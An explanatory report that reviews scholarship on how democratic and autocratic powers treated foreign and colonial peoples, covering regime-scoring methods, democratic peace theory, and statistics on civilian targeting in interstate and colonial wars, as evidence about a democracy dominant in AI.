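# How powerful democracies have treated foreign peoples, and what the record predicts about a democracy dominant in AI

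## What is being compared, and how it can be measured

Historians and political scientists have long asked whether powerful democracies treat foreign peoples better than powerful autocracies do. Britain, France, Belgium and the United States held elections at home while they ruled colonies, fought wars of conquest or chose governments for weaker countries. Tsarist Russia, Imperial Japan and the Soviet Union did similar things without free elections. Scholars have compared the two groups by counting wars, coups and deaths, and by tracing how former colonies fared.

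Some AI developers and strategists argue that democracies should lead in advanced AI. A large enough lead would give one government more power over other peoples than most empires had, and the argument depends partly on how a democracy would use that power. The main evidence is how democracies have treated foreign peoples in the past, although no state has yet held such a lead.

In this report, regime type means whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy. The metropole is the ruling state at the centre of an empire, as distinct from its colonies. A democratic hegemon is a democracy strong enough to impose its will on many weaker peoples. Outsiders are people who are subject to a state's power but have no vote in it. Taken literally, that would include nearly everyone in an autocracy, where votes decide little, so for autocracies the term covers only peoples whom the state conquered or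 whose governments it controlled from abroad.

### How scholars score regimes

Statistical studies usually take regime type from one of two datasets, Polity and V-Dem.

Polity's coders read histories of each independent state and rate its government for every year since 1800. They look at how the country picks its chief executive, what limits that person's power, and how freely groups compete in politics. *Polity IV Project* (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers 2013), the dataset's manual, explains how these ratings become two scores from 0 to 10, one for democracy and one for autocracy. Limits on the executive count most toward the democracy score, with four points for a state whose legislature can match or overrule its leader. Fully competitive political participation adds three points, competitive election of the executive two, and open access to the office one. Subtracting the autocracy score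 from the democracy score gives a total between −10 and +10. *The Polity Project*, a web page of the Center for Systemic Peace, which runs the dataset, suggests classing states from −10 to −6 as autocracies, those from +6 to +10 as democracies, and those in between as "anocracies", or mixed regimes.

That list of points does not include the share of adults who may vote. It also omits civil liberties, which Marshall and colleagues call an essential element of democracy but do not code.

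V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, counts the vote directly. Its main measure, the Electoral Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and combines five parts, as Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, explain: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). Country experts rate most of what goes into these parts, and a statistical model merges their ratings and estimates how uncertain the result is. The formula is

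Index = ½ (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4).

A strong part can make up for a weak one in the second half of the formula but not in the first, where one low number pulls down the whole product. Coppedge and colleagues treat 0.5 as roughly the score above which scholars tend to call a country an electoral democracy in a minimal sense.

### Elected parliaments, voteless subjects

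The two methods can give different results for the states that matter most here. Britain had an elected parliament and strong limits on its executive long before most of its people could vote. After the 1884 reform, around 55 percent of adult men and no women could vote, or a little over a quarter of all adults. Britain adopted universal male suffrage only in 1918, when most women over thirty also gained the vote. The French Third Republic (1870–1940) let nearly all men vote but no women.

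Suppose a state scores 0.9 on the other four parts of V-Dem's index. With suffrage at 0.28, about the British level after 1884, the formula gives 0.50, right on the threshold. With universal male suffrage, which counts as 0.5, it gives 0.59, and with full suffrage 0.78. These examples show how much suffrage, which Polity leaves out, can change the score, though they are not V-Dem's actual scores for Britain or France. The Center for Systemic Peace acknowledges in its notes on Polity's country histories that earlier democracies left a majority of their people without the vote, whereas democracy today requires universal suffrage. A study that gives Britain the same label in 1900 and 2000 is therefore comparing rather different governments.

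Colonial subjects had even less power. No British colony elected a member of the parliament in London. A few French possessions, among them Martinique, Réunion and four coastal towns in Senegal, sent deputies to Paris, but the great majority of people under French colonial rule could not elect any. Neither dataset lowers the colonial power's score for this. Marshall and colleagues assume that a colony is a separate polity and do not code it. According to Our World in Data's *Share of population with suffrage*, V-Dem's suffrage measure is the share of adult *citizens* with a legal right to vote in national elections, and most colonial subjects were not citizens in that sense.

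V-Dem scores many colonies as separate countries. *Country Coding Units* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues 2026) explains that styles of government varied so much across the British Empire that a single score for the whole would make no sense. Anyone who wants one can average the parts, perhaps weighted by population. For example, if a hypothetical metropole of 40 million people scores 0.6 and its colonies, with 360 million people, score 0.1, the weighted average is 0.15, which is too low for the empire to count as a democracy.

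V-Dem treats land empires differently, scoring the Russian Empire and the Soviet Union as single countries on the grounds that their rulers governed them in a fairly centralized way. Kazakhs therefore count as insiders of a Soviet autocracy, while Indians under British rule count as inhabitants of a separate country. This is defensible for measuring democracy, but it causes trouble for measuring how states treat outsiders, because a study that looks only at conduct beyond a state's coded borders would miss much of what Russian and Soviet governments did to conquered peoples.

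Regime labels can change within a few years. The Center for Systemic Peace scored the United States +8 in 2021 but 0 from 20 January 2025, and no longer counts it as a democracy. The Center believes that a July 2024 Supreme Court ruling on presidential immunity, and what followed, left the executive without effective limits. This is one institute's judgement, posted as a notice on its website while its released data still end in 2018, and a reader may well think "unlimited" too strong a word for a president who still faces courts and elections. Even so, the phrase "a democracy dominant in AI" assumes that the dominant state is a democracy now and will remain one.

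### Three tests

Scholars can put the question in three ways, and the answers need not agree.

One test compares democracies with autocracies that had real power over foreign peoples. It bears most directly on the argument about AI, which concerns a choice between possible leaders. Five autocracies stand out. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own property until 1908. Tsarist Russia conquered the Caucasus and Central Asia. Imperial Japan ruled Taiwan and Korea and later occupied much of China and Southeast Asia. Portugal under António Salazar, dictator from 1932 to 1968, held on to Angola, Mozambique and Guinea by force. The Soviet Union ruled many nations within its borders and dominated other states in Eastern Europe.

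None of the five cases fits its category perfectly. Leopold had absolute power in the Congo while he was also the constitutional monarch of Belgium, which had an elected parliament. His Congo therefore counts as autocratic only if a colony is classified by how it was ruled, not by its ruler's home government. Japan had competing parties while it governed Korea and Taiwan, and from 1925 nearly all Japanese men could vote.

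Another test is to compare a single state before and after it democratized. Its geography, its rivals and often its colonies stay roughly the same, which removes many of the differences that complicate a comparison between, say, Britain and Japan. But other things change over time. Britain, for instance, widened its franchise in steps from 1832 onwards, and in the same decades it gained steamships, machine guns and most of its African territory. Colonial war can also help bring about democracy, as well as being ended by it. Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974 and its African colonies were independent by the end of 1975, but the officers who overthrew the dictatorship did so largely because they were tired of fighting in Africa.

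The remaining test compares one democracy's conduct toward its citizens with its conduct toward outsiders at the same time. If elections protect people because leaders fear being voted out, the protection should weaken or stop for people who cannot vote. A gap in treatment would fit that account, but outsiders usually differ from citizens in other ways: they live further away, they are often poorer or of another race, and some are fighting the state. People at home without an effective vote help to separate these causes. Black citizens in much of the American South before 1965 lived near white voters and under the same government, so distance cannot explain how officials treated them, though race still can.

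This comparison is of little use for judging autocracies. A dictator who treats his own people as badly as he treats foreigners has no gap, but he deserves no credit for that. A democracy can treat foreigners much worse than its citizens and still treat those foreigners better than an autocracy would. Critics of democratic empires tend to point to the gap between citizens and foreigners, while defenders tend to point to the comparison with autocracies, and both may be right about the facts.

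### What distorts the comparison

Strong states were often democracies. Britain had the largest empire in 1900 and the United States was the strongest power after 1945, while most autocracies in either period were too weak to conquer or overthrow anyone far from their borders. A count of harmful acts by regime type therefore reflects differences in power as well. Controlling for power only partly fixes this, because the record contains few very strong states and hardly any strong autocracies, so a statistical model's estimate of how strong autocracies would have behaved is largely a guess.

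Era also affects the comparison. Democracies became more common over the same period that colonial conquest lost its legitimacy, so in a simple average, a change that affected democracies and autocracies alike may look like an effect of democracy. Research on colonial wars, meaning wars between a state and a non-sovereign people outside its borders, shows how much this matters. *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace* (Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen, 2003) examines how such wars bear on the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, and splits the record into colonial, imperialist and postcolonial periods. Without controls, democracies appeared more prone to colonial war. With a suitable set of control variables that relationship disappeared, and after the Second World War democracies fought such wars less often than other states. Ravlo and colleagues suspect that a change in how people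 perceived non-Europeans explains the later pattern. Few autocracies still had overseas colonies to fight over by then, so the postwar result rests on a small group of states.

Secrecy hides cases, and it is hard to know whether the missing ones make democracies look better or worse than autocracies. Governments that face voters have a reason to conceal operations that voters might dislike, but they also tend to have courts, newspapers and rules for releasing old files, which bring many of those operations to light decades later. Autocracies may leave fewer records that outsiders can read. A dataset of known secret operations could therefore overstate the democratic share.

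The records of deaths are worse. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff notes that colonial authorities in Africa and Asia recorded few or no births and deaths, and that perpetrators seldom document what they do. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel tried to total all the people whom governments had deliberately killed in the twentieth century, which he called "democide". His first figure, for 1900 to 1986, was about 169 million. He later raised it to 262 million, after he increased his estimate for colonial killing and decided that the Chinese famine of 1959–61 was an intended result of policy. That increase is large enough to change how regimes compare. Harff also objected that his numbers leaned toward the highest estimates. Famines in democracies' colonies raise the same question of whether the deaths were intended.

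A comparison also needs a rule for harm done by client governments, as when a powerful state arms and pays a foreign government that kills its own people. Historians can attribute all, some or none of those deaths to the sponsor. They can ask whether the sponsor knew about the killing, whether it could have stopped it, and whether the client would have killed anyway without help. Any rule will be partly arbitrary, but it should at least be the same for both sides, so if historians hold Washington responsible for its clients, they should also hold Moscow responsible for its own.

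### Totals and rates

In an invented example, a democracy fights 40 colonial wars and targets civilians in 30 of them, while an autocracy fights 10 and targets civilians in 9. The democracy targets civilians in a smaller share of its wars (75% against 90%) but in more wars overall, so which one looks worse depends on the measure.

| Invented figures | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial wars | 40 | 10 |
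| Wars in which it targeted civilians | 30 | 9 |
| Share of its wars | 75% | 90% |
| Share of weaker peoples within reach, if it could reach 200 and 20 | 15% | 45% |
| Share of weaker peoples within reach, if both could reach 100 | 30% | 9% |

The democracy did more than three times as much harm in total, but the autocracy was worse per war because it targeted civilians in nine of its ten wars, compared with 30 of the democracy's 40. That difference of 15 percentage points is weak evidence that regime type matters. If it made no difference, and the 39 wars with civilian targeting fell at random among the 50, the autocracy's ten wars would still include nine or more of them about 29 percent of the time.

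The rate per war also leaves out how often each state goes to war, which is a large part of what outsiders have to fear. The last two rows try to capture this by showing what share of the weaker peoples within a state's reach suffered such a war, assuming each war was against a different people. If the democracy was the stronger state and could reach 200 peoples while the autocracy could reach 20, the democracy looks much better. If both could reach the same 100 peoples, the democracy looks far worse, because it chose to fight four times as often. Researchers can't determine which row is right from the war counts alone. They also need an estimate of which peoples each state could have attacked but did not, and historians rarely have a list of these.

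In every row, a war in which soldiers killed 500 civilians counts the same as one in which they killed 200,000. The rates therefore need estimates of deaths beside them, though those estimates have all the weaknesses of colonial records.

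## Democratic peace theory and wars against weaker peoples

Democracies have rarely if ever fought wars against each other. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace, and American presidents have used it to argue that spreading democracy makes the world safer. Most research on it looks at pairs of states, or dyads. The dyadic claim is that two democracies are unlikely to fight each other, while the monadic claim is that democracies are more peaceful toward everyone, including non-democracies.

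The dyadic claim, that democracies rarely fight each other, does not apply to a weak people without an elected government. Only the monadic claim, that democracies are more peaceful in general, would cover them, and the evidence for it is weaker. *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2018) summarizes earlier research as finding that democracies go to war about as often as other states, but hardly ever with each other.

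### From Kant to Doyle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012), in *Permanent Friends?*, point out that this argument is monadic, since citizens should be as reluctant to die fighting a tyrant as fighting another republic. Kant also rejected conquest. He thought foreigners had a right to visit and offer trade, and he condemned coastal peoples who robbed ships and enslaved stranded sailors, but he held that conquering these peoples would be equally wrong.

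The political scientist Michael Doyle started the modern debate in 1983 with a two-part article. In the first part, he argued that liberal states, by which he meant roughly those with representative government, legal rights and private property, had kept the peace among themselves since the 1790s. Scholars less often quote the second part, *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2*, in which Doyle (1983) calls liberalism a striking failure as a guide to dealing with non-liberal countries. He uses David Hume's phrase "imprudent vehemence" for its most familiar fault.

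Doyle traces the fault to the same features that help liberal states get along with each other. Liberals think a government is legitimate only if it respects and represents its people, so they distrust governments that do not and tend to discount their right to be left alone. Liberal states also trade less with such countries, so one quarrel can dominate the relationship. And because their politics are open, lobbies and ambitious candidates can push for confrontation. Doyle argues that when the opponent was as strong as the Soviet Union, liberal states repeatedly missed chances to negotiate. He thinks their record toward weak countries is in many respects worse, "for here power is added to confusion".

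One of Doyle's examples is settlement. Europeans moved onto land where tribes hunted, which destroyed the tribes' livelihood. The tribes attacked, the settlers called for help, and a government that had promised to protect its citizens sent troops. Officials could defend each step as protecting someone's rights, yet the outcome was conquest. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill openly defended such rule. He thought "barbarous nations" could not return the respect that civilized nations showed one another, so they had no right to be left alone, only a right to treatment that would make them civilized as soon as possible. Doyle adds that, in practice, liberal empires also suppressed local liberals who wanted self-rule.

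Doyle argues that ordinary power politics, which any strong state would have practised, doesn't fully explain American interventions in the Cold War, because they often went against the country's own strategic interest. American involvement in the wars in Vietnam and Angola, for example, made both countries more dependent on the Soviet Union. But he concedes that liberal and strategic motives are hard to separate in a contest between a liberal and a communist superpower. His cases refute the idea that liberal states are peaceful toward everyone. They can't show that liberal states treated outsiders worse than autocracies did, because he gives no comparable account of what autocratic empires did to weak peoples.

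### What each explanation implies for a weak people

Scholars still disagree about why democracies do not fight each other, and their explanations have different implications for outsiders.

According to the norms explanation, people in democracies are used to settling disputes by bargaining and voting, and their leaders do the same in foreign policy. They expect other democracies to share this habit, so both sides can safely compromise, but they do not expect it from a dictator or a people they consider uncivilized. A weak non-democratic people therefore gets little protection from these norms, and Mill's argument shows how liberals can turn the lack of shared norms into a reason for conquest. The stronger side's beliefs matter more than the facts, so a liberal government could decide that a people were unfit for equal treatment even if they had councils that chose their chiefs and limited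 their power.

Institutional explanations start from the limits on a democratic leader, who usually needs money from a legislature and faces an opposition, a free press and the next election. These limits should apply to any war, so they give weak peoples some protection, but how much depends on the burden the war puts on voters. A few thousand professional soldiers, or troops from another colony, could often win a colonial war with little burden on anyone who had a vote. *How far is it from Königsberg to Kandahar?* (Geis and Wagner 2011), a critical review of this research, cites Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's conclusion that democratic leaders almost never start a war that is unpopular at the time. That conclusion still allows for popular wars against weak opponents.

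Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, start instead from leaders' wish to stay in office, an approach that became known as selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may number millions, while in a dictatorship it may consist of a few generals, officials and rich families. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as jobs and contracts, or with public goods, such as safety or victory in war, which everyone enjoys. As the coalition grows, each supporter's share of the private goods shrinks.

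To see how this affects war, suppose a government can either divide 500 units of money equally among its supporters or spend it on extra war effort that raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If victory is worth 1 unit to each supporter, the extra effort is worth 0.2 to each. In a coalition of 100, each supporter's share of the money would be 5 units, so they prefer the money, but in a coalition of 10,000 it would be only 0.05, so they prefer the effort. The preference switches at 2,500 supporters, where each share is exactly 0.2.

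Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders put more resources into a war than autocrats do. Democratic leaders are also more likely to lose office after a defeat, so they start only wars that they expect to win. Two democracies therefore rarely fight, because each would face an opponent who tries hard and neither could be confident of victory. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone respecting rights or disliking war. A weak people is an attractive target, because a strong democracy can expect to beat them. They also have no say in who leads the democracy or stays in office, so a leader loses no supporters by treating them badly.

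The theory does imply that democratic leaders should have less reason to conquer weaker peoples for plunder. A king who conquers a gold mine can share it among a few dozen allies, but a president who shares it among millions of voters will gain little loyalty. This restraint is weaker when a small group of investors or settlers influences the leader and would collect most of the gains.

According to *Selectorate theory*, a set of university course notes, the 1999 article treats colonial conquest as a problem for the norms explanation. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), Bueno de Mesquita applies the same reasoning to colonial rulers in Africa, arguing that they acted mainly to keep office and its rewards, whether or not they were racists. If he is right, giving colonial subjects a say in who ruled them would have helped them more than replacing prejudiced officials with fair-minded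 ones.

### Evidence from colonial wars

A democracy and a non-democracy are more likely to fight each other than two democracies or two non-democracies are. Ravlo and colleagues point out that if democracies commonly saw colonized peoples as undemocratic, democratic peace theory predicts that they would fight many colonial wars. That would explain the link between democracy and colonial war that the study found before adding controls.

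Whether those controls give the right answer depends on what caused what. Chiba and Gartzke (2021) explain the general problem in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, and it matters a good deal for empires. Suppose strong states fight more colonial wars. If some other cause, such as early industry, made Britain both strong and democratic, researchers should control for strength, or they will blame democracy for the effects of power. But if democracy helped make Britain strong, as selectorate theory might predict, controlling for strength hides one of the ways democracy led to colonial war.

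The estimates with and without controls also measure different things. With good controls, a researcher can estimate whether an autocracy of the same strength would have fought more. The raw rate is closer to what weaker peoples went through, and a democratic hegemon is strong by definition.

Democracies look better at the end of empire. Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, studied conflict between imperial states and their colonies from 1900 to 1994 and found that democratic metropoles were significantly less likely to go to war with their colonies over independence. The colony's own regime type had no significant effect, so the finding is monadic and covers colonies with no democratic institutions. Goldsmith and He attribute it mostly to institutional limits on the executive, rather than to mass politics or party competition.

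This is some of the best evidence in democracies' favour, because it concerns people who could not vote and whom the colonial power had every opportunity to fight. But dozens of these colonies belonged to Britain or France, and a decision about one often affected the others, so the evidence comes from fewer independent choices than the number of colonies suggests. The study also leaves out the original conquests, most of which happened before 1900. A parliament that let a colony go in 1960 may have funded the army that took it in the 1890s. France's wars in Indochina and Algeria show that the limits on a democratic executive could fail badly even in the period studied.

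Goldsmith and He also found that war was more likely when colony and metropole were closer to equal in power. A very weak colony may have stayed at peace because it had no means to fight. If so, we can infer little from the absence of war about how the metropole treated the people there.

Studies of relations between independent states after 1945 also give some support to the monadic claim. Davis and Leeds (1999), in *Beneath the Surface*, examined all kinds of friendly and hostile dealings between states from 1953 to 1978, not only wars. More democratic states behaved more cooperatively, especially toward other democracies. Non-democracies treated democracies with more hostility and less cooperation, so Doyle's liberal states may not have started all the trouble he describes. A study like this excludes colonies and can easily miss hostile acts that governments kept secret.

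Rudolph Rummel, who later compiled the totals of government killing, reported that between 1946 and 1980 the freest states were the least likely to engage in any form of conflict. Doyle considered the analysis careful but did not accept its general conclusion, because his survey went back to the 1790s and included liberal imperialism. Both results can be true if democracies changed after 1945, or if conquest became less acceptable for all kinds of states.

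### Disputes over the theory

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that the explanations for the democratic peace do not work as claimed. If democracies carried their domestic norms abroad, he reasoned, Britain and France would not have fought so many wars to take and keep colonies. He doubted that voters restrain leaders much, since most wars burden only a small part of the population. He also questioned whether democratic leaders have more to fear from defeat than autocrats do, because an autocrat who falls from power may face prison or death.

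Defenders replied that the theories are about probabilities, so a list of exceptions cannot refute them. They could add that democratic norms were meant to apply only between democracies. This would preserve the dyadic claim, that democracies rarely fight each other, but the norms would then not protect anyone else. Altman and colleagues say that scholars are slowly abandoning the norms explanation and turning to institutional ones.

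Chiba and Gartzke question the dyadic claim. Peace may help countries become democratic, and other conditions may produce both peace and democracy, so the correlation need not mean that democracy prevents war. To isolate democracy's effect, they use the fertility rate as an instrumental variable, arguing that falling fertility drives democratization without directly causing or preventing war. In data on neighbouring states from 1960 to 2010, they find no pacifying effect when both states are democracies. Democracies appear *more* likely than non-democracies to attack democracies.

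This depends heavily on the instrument. Falling fertility tends to accompany rising incomes and a smaller share of young men, either of which might affect war directly. Chiba and Gartzke run tests that support their assumption, but no test can prove it. Their sample also includes only states that share a land border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea. This leaves out the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, so the study provides little evidence about a hegemon's wars on distant and weaker countries.

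Other researchers think that similarity between governments matters as much as democracy. Altman and colleagues report that Scott Bennett (2006) found pairs of autocracies 35 percent less likely to come into conflict than mixed pairs, and pairs of democracies 55 percent less likely. Democratic pairs were also 82 percent less likely than autocratic pairs to fight full-scale wars. Altman and colleagues ran their own test using V-Dem's continuous democracy scores, without a cut-off between democracies and other states. War was less likely when two states had a high average score, and more likely when their scores were far apart.

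On these numbers, strong democracies and weak autocracies are prone to fight each other. The figures do not show which side usually started the fighting. A low rate of war between autocracies also does not mean that strong ones treated weak ones well, since a weak state may have obeyed without a fight.

Geis and Wagner object that scholars have too often treated the violence of democracies as an embarrassment for the theory, or as a leftover from pre-democratic times, rather than as one of its main subjects. They argue that the same liberal norms that make democracies patient with each other can make them militant toward everyone else. Ravlo and colleagues, and Goldsmith and He, answer part of this criticism by including colonial wars in their statistics.

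### What outsiders can expect

Democratic peace theory offers the most reassurance to people who already have a recognized democracy. Everyone else has to rely on the limits that parliaments and elections place on democratic leaders. Those limits seem to have helped some colonies leave empires without a war, but they did not stop democracies from conquering them in the first place.

In principle, a weak people could gain greater protection by becoming democratic. But the stronger state judges whether it counts as a democracy, and during the Cold War the United States secretly helped to overthrow several elected governments. Strong democracies may also impose democracy themselves. George W. Bush's administration used democratic peace theory to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which embarrassed many of the scholars who had developed it. Geis and Wagner warn that dividing the world into democracies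 and the rest can make such wars seem legitimate and give democracies unearned privileges.

Even fellow democracies may be less safe than the historical record suggests. Gartzke and Weisiger argue that democracies cooperated partly because they were few and faced powerful autocracies. As democracies become stronger and more common, that shared threat shrinks and disagreements among them matter more. If they are right, the peace among democracies could weaken just when one of them becomes strong enough to need no allies.

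## Whether democracies target foreign civilians less in war

Scholars of the democratic peace mostly study whether states go to war, not how they treat civilians during one, but their theories lead to conflicting expectations about both sides of that treatment. If people in democracies learn to respect individual rights, their governments should kill fewer foreign civilians. But if democratic leaders fear losing office after a defeat, as selectorate theory holds, they may be quicker to bomb or starve an enemy's population when a war goes badly, especially if this saves soldiers whose families vote.

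### How researchers count attacks on civilians

Many studies use the political scientist Alexander Downes's definition of civilian victimization as a wartime strategy that targets and kills noncombatants, or tries to. A strategy that kills many civilians because it makes no attempt to tell them from soldiers also counts. The definition excludes isolated crimes by soldiers because it covers only strategies that political or military leaders chose. Researchers read histories of each war and record whether each state that fought in it used widespread, repeated and systematic massacre, starvation, indiscriminate bombardment or forced relocation.

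Other researchers estimate how many civilians a state killed on purpose, or record only whether it killed more than 50,000, the usual threshold for mass killing. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same wars. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy each fight ten wars. The democracy kills 1,000 civilians in eight of them and 100,000 in each of the other two, while the autocracy kills 1,000 in six and 10,000 in each of the other four. Researchers often take the logarithm of each death count so that a few very deadly wars do not dominate the average, and on that scale the two states have the same average. But the democracy killed 208,000 civilians in total and the autocracy killed 46,000, and only the democracy killed more than 50,000 in a single war.

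### Wars between states

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that regime type explained how many civilians a state intentionally killed. It also found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer, even when the state was a democracy or when both sides had joined the treaty. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition (where each side tries to wear the other down), campaigns against guerrillas, and wars with ambitious aims. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments kill civilians when they expect it to bring an early surrender or cripple the enemy's war production.

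*Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) studied the same period and got a worse result for democracies, which were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, democracies killed more civilians than they did in other wars, and about as many as autocracies did, perhaps more. Downes found no support for the idea that democracies choose wars they can win quickly, which should spare civilians. Democracies also did not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars.

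The finding about 50,000 deaths probably rests on few cases. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023), a study mainly of colonial wars, includes a table of twentieth-century wars between states in which 6.9 percent of 232 participants, or about 16, committed mass killing. Britain and the United States fought in both world wars and had the navies and bombers to kill on that scale, so they could account for much of the difference.

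Valentino and colleagues could not say precisely why some of their results differed from those in an earlier article by Downes, but they noted two differences in method. Downes used a yes-or-no measure where they estimated deaths, and he left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. They thought this ability was hard to judge objectively, so they kept every state and controlled for military strength. Researchers who keep states that never had a chance to harm civilians may mistake weakness for restraint, but if they drop them, the result depends on their own judgement about who had a chance.

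In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes argues that governments target civilians mainly when they are desperate to avoid defeat or to save their own soldiers' lives, or when they want to annex land and see its inhabitants as a threat. He concludes that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. His cases include the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War and the bombing campaigns of the Second. In the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, he argues, civilians died but were not the target, because the attackers won quickly against much weaker armies. On this account, a democracy with overwhelming power should rarely target civilians unless it wants to annex territory or gets stuck in a long war.

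In *Victims of War* (2008), a review of Downes's book, the historian Hew Strachan doubts that desperation is the full explanation and argues that regime type mattered more than Downes allows, at least in the two world wars. The Allies hoped that hungry or bombed Germans would overthrow their rulers, so the democratic belief that a people can remove a tyrant became a reason to attack German civilians. Strachan also thinks democracies fought long wars partly because they believed they were defending their core values. If so, controlling for wars of attrition in a statistical model may remove part of the effect of democracy that the model is meant to measure.

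The enemy's identity may matter too, although Valentino and colleagues found no effect of ethnic or religious differences. Fazal and Greene (2014), in *A Particular Difference*, thought earlier researchers had tested the wrong difference. They looked instead at whether a European state was fighting a non-European one, because the laws of war developed among European states. They added this variable to three earlier analyses, including those by Downes and by Valentino and colleagues, and found that civilian targeting and other violations of the laws of war were significantly more likely in wars between a European and a non-European state than in other wars.

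### Prisoners

Democracies have a better record with captured soldiers. Wallace, in *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?* (2012), rated the abuse of prisoners, such as execution, torture and hard labour, in 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003. Democracies were significantly less likely to commit severe abuse. But about a quarter of democracies treated prisoners fairly brutally, and just under a quarter of autocracies treated them fairly well.

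Some of this restraint seems to depend on the enemy's power to retaliate. When both sides held prisoners, democracies were 19 percentage points less likely than other states to commit severe abuse. When only one side did, democracies were still less likely to, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wallace suggests that democratic leaders have more to fear from retaliation because voters care about their own captured soldiers. If he is right, a people too weak to take prisoners has little reason to expect the same restraint. His study also leaves out colonial wars, in which one side was often that weak.

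States that wanted to annex territory were more likely to abuse prisoners, whatever their regime type. In an interview with Rutgers University, Wallace said that former soldiers are often the greatest threat to a conqueror, because they have the age and experience to lead a resistance.

### Colonial wars

MacDonald collected 193 cases of a state fighting in a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. The cases cover European states and other great powers fighting non-sovereign peoples outside Europe, in wars that killed at least 1,000 people on both sides combined. The data include American wars against Native Americans and Russian wars in Central Asia, but not China's conquest of Tibet.

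Colonial powers targeted civilians in 76 percent of these cases, compared with 31 percent for states in interstate wars. The colonial powers burned villages in 72 percent of cases, executed prisoners without a proper trial in 55 percent, and destroyed food in 45 percent. Mass killing occurred in 12 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent in interstate wars.

The 76 and 31 percent figures are not quite comparable because they count different acts. The interstate figure comes from Downes's data. MacDonald explains in an appendix that the list of qualifying acts for colonial wars also included village burning and collective punishments such as fines, embargoes and curfews. MacDonald accepts that this may stretch the concept, but says that most powers that used these methods also used others on Downes's list. The mass-killing figures avoid this problem and still show a large gap.

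Downes had found that colonial powers targeted civilians in only 29 percent of the 84 cases he examined. MacDonald suspects the difference comes from a larger and more complete list of wars and from newer historical research. British conduct in the Arab Revolt of 1936–39, for instance, had a reputation for restraint until historians uncovered serious abuses.

The longer list probably cannot explain the whole gap. Downes counted about 24 cases of victimization among 84, and MacDonald about 146 among 193. If all of Downes's cases are on MacDonald's list, MacDonald must have found victimization in at least 13 cases where Downes did not, even if colonial powers targeted civilians in all of the other 109. New research or the wider definition could account for these.

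MacDonald then estimated how different conditions changed the chance that a colonial power would target civilians, holding the others constant.

| Condition | Chance without it | Chance with it | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents fought as guerrillas | 79% | 97% | 18 |
| Colonial power saw opponents as a different race | 33% | 79% | 46 |
| Settler colony, compared with direct rule | 19% | 81% | 61 |
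| Indirect rule, compared with direct rule | 19% | 53% | 34 |

The settler row is a point out because of rounding.

MacDonald's case histories suggest how each condition worked. Armies burned crops and villages to deprive guerrillas of food and frighten anyone who might help them. Officers argued that peoples they considered uncivilized did not deserve the protection of the laws of war. Settlers wanted land, cattle and labour. Under indirect rule, empires with too few officials relied on local allies, who often had their own rivals to attack. During a 1900 war against the Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, British officials recruited the Ashanti's traditional enemies and did nothing while these recruits murdered, raped and enslaved civilians.

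The figure for race is the least secure. Only about 21 of the 193 cases involved opponents whom the colonial power saw as racially similar. Judging by percentages in MacDonald's appendix, colonial powers targeted civilians in about 17 of them, or 81 percent, which is slightly more than in the other cases. The 46-point effect appears only after MacDonald allows for other conditions, above all settlers, because about four-fifths of the wars against racially similar opponents took place in settler colonies. Race may well have mattered, but this estimate depends heavily on how well the model separates the effect of race from that of settlement.

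### Regime type in colonial wars

Regime type is only a control variable in these models, and MacDonald's article says little about it, but the appendix gives its coefficient. Counting a state as a democracy if it scored 7 or more on Polity, MacDonald estimated an effect of 0.094, with a standard error of 0.41. The estimate is far from statistically significant and, if anything, suggests that democracies are very slightly worse.

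Converted to probabilities, the coefficient implies that in a war where an autocracy would have a 79 percent chance of targeting civilians, a democracy would have about an 80 percent chance. Given the uncertainty in the data, the democracy's chance could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. MacDonald found no sign that democracies behaved better in colonial wars, but could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

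The result barely changes with other methods. When MacDonald compared each colonial power only with itself at different times, the coefficient was 0.070. With V-Dem's liberal democracy index in place of Polity, it was −0.315, but the standard error was 1.59, so we can learn very little from it. The controls do not seem to mask much of an effect either. If democracies had harmed civilians by, say, founding more settler colonies, an effect should have appeared when MacDonald left out the settler and indirect-rule variables, but the coefficient stayed near zero, at 0.038.

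MacDonald's list of cases also shows how much democracies differed from one another.

| Colonial power | Cases | Cases with civilian victimization | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 74 | 44 | 59% |
| France | 38 | 31 | 82% |
| United States | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Russia and Soviet Union | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Spain | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Netherlands | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Portugal | 8 | 8 | 100% |

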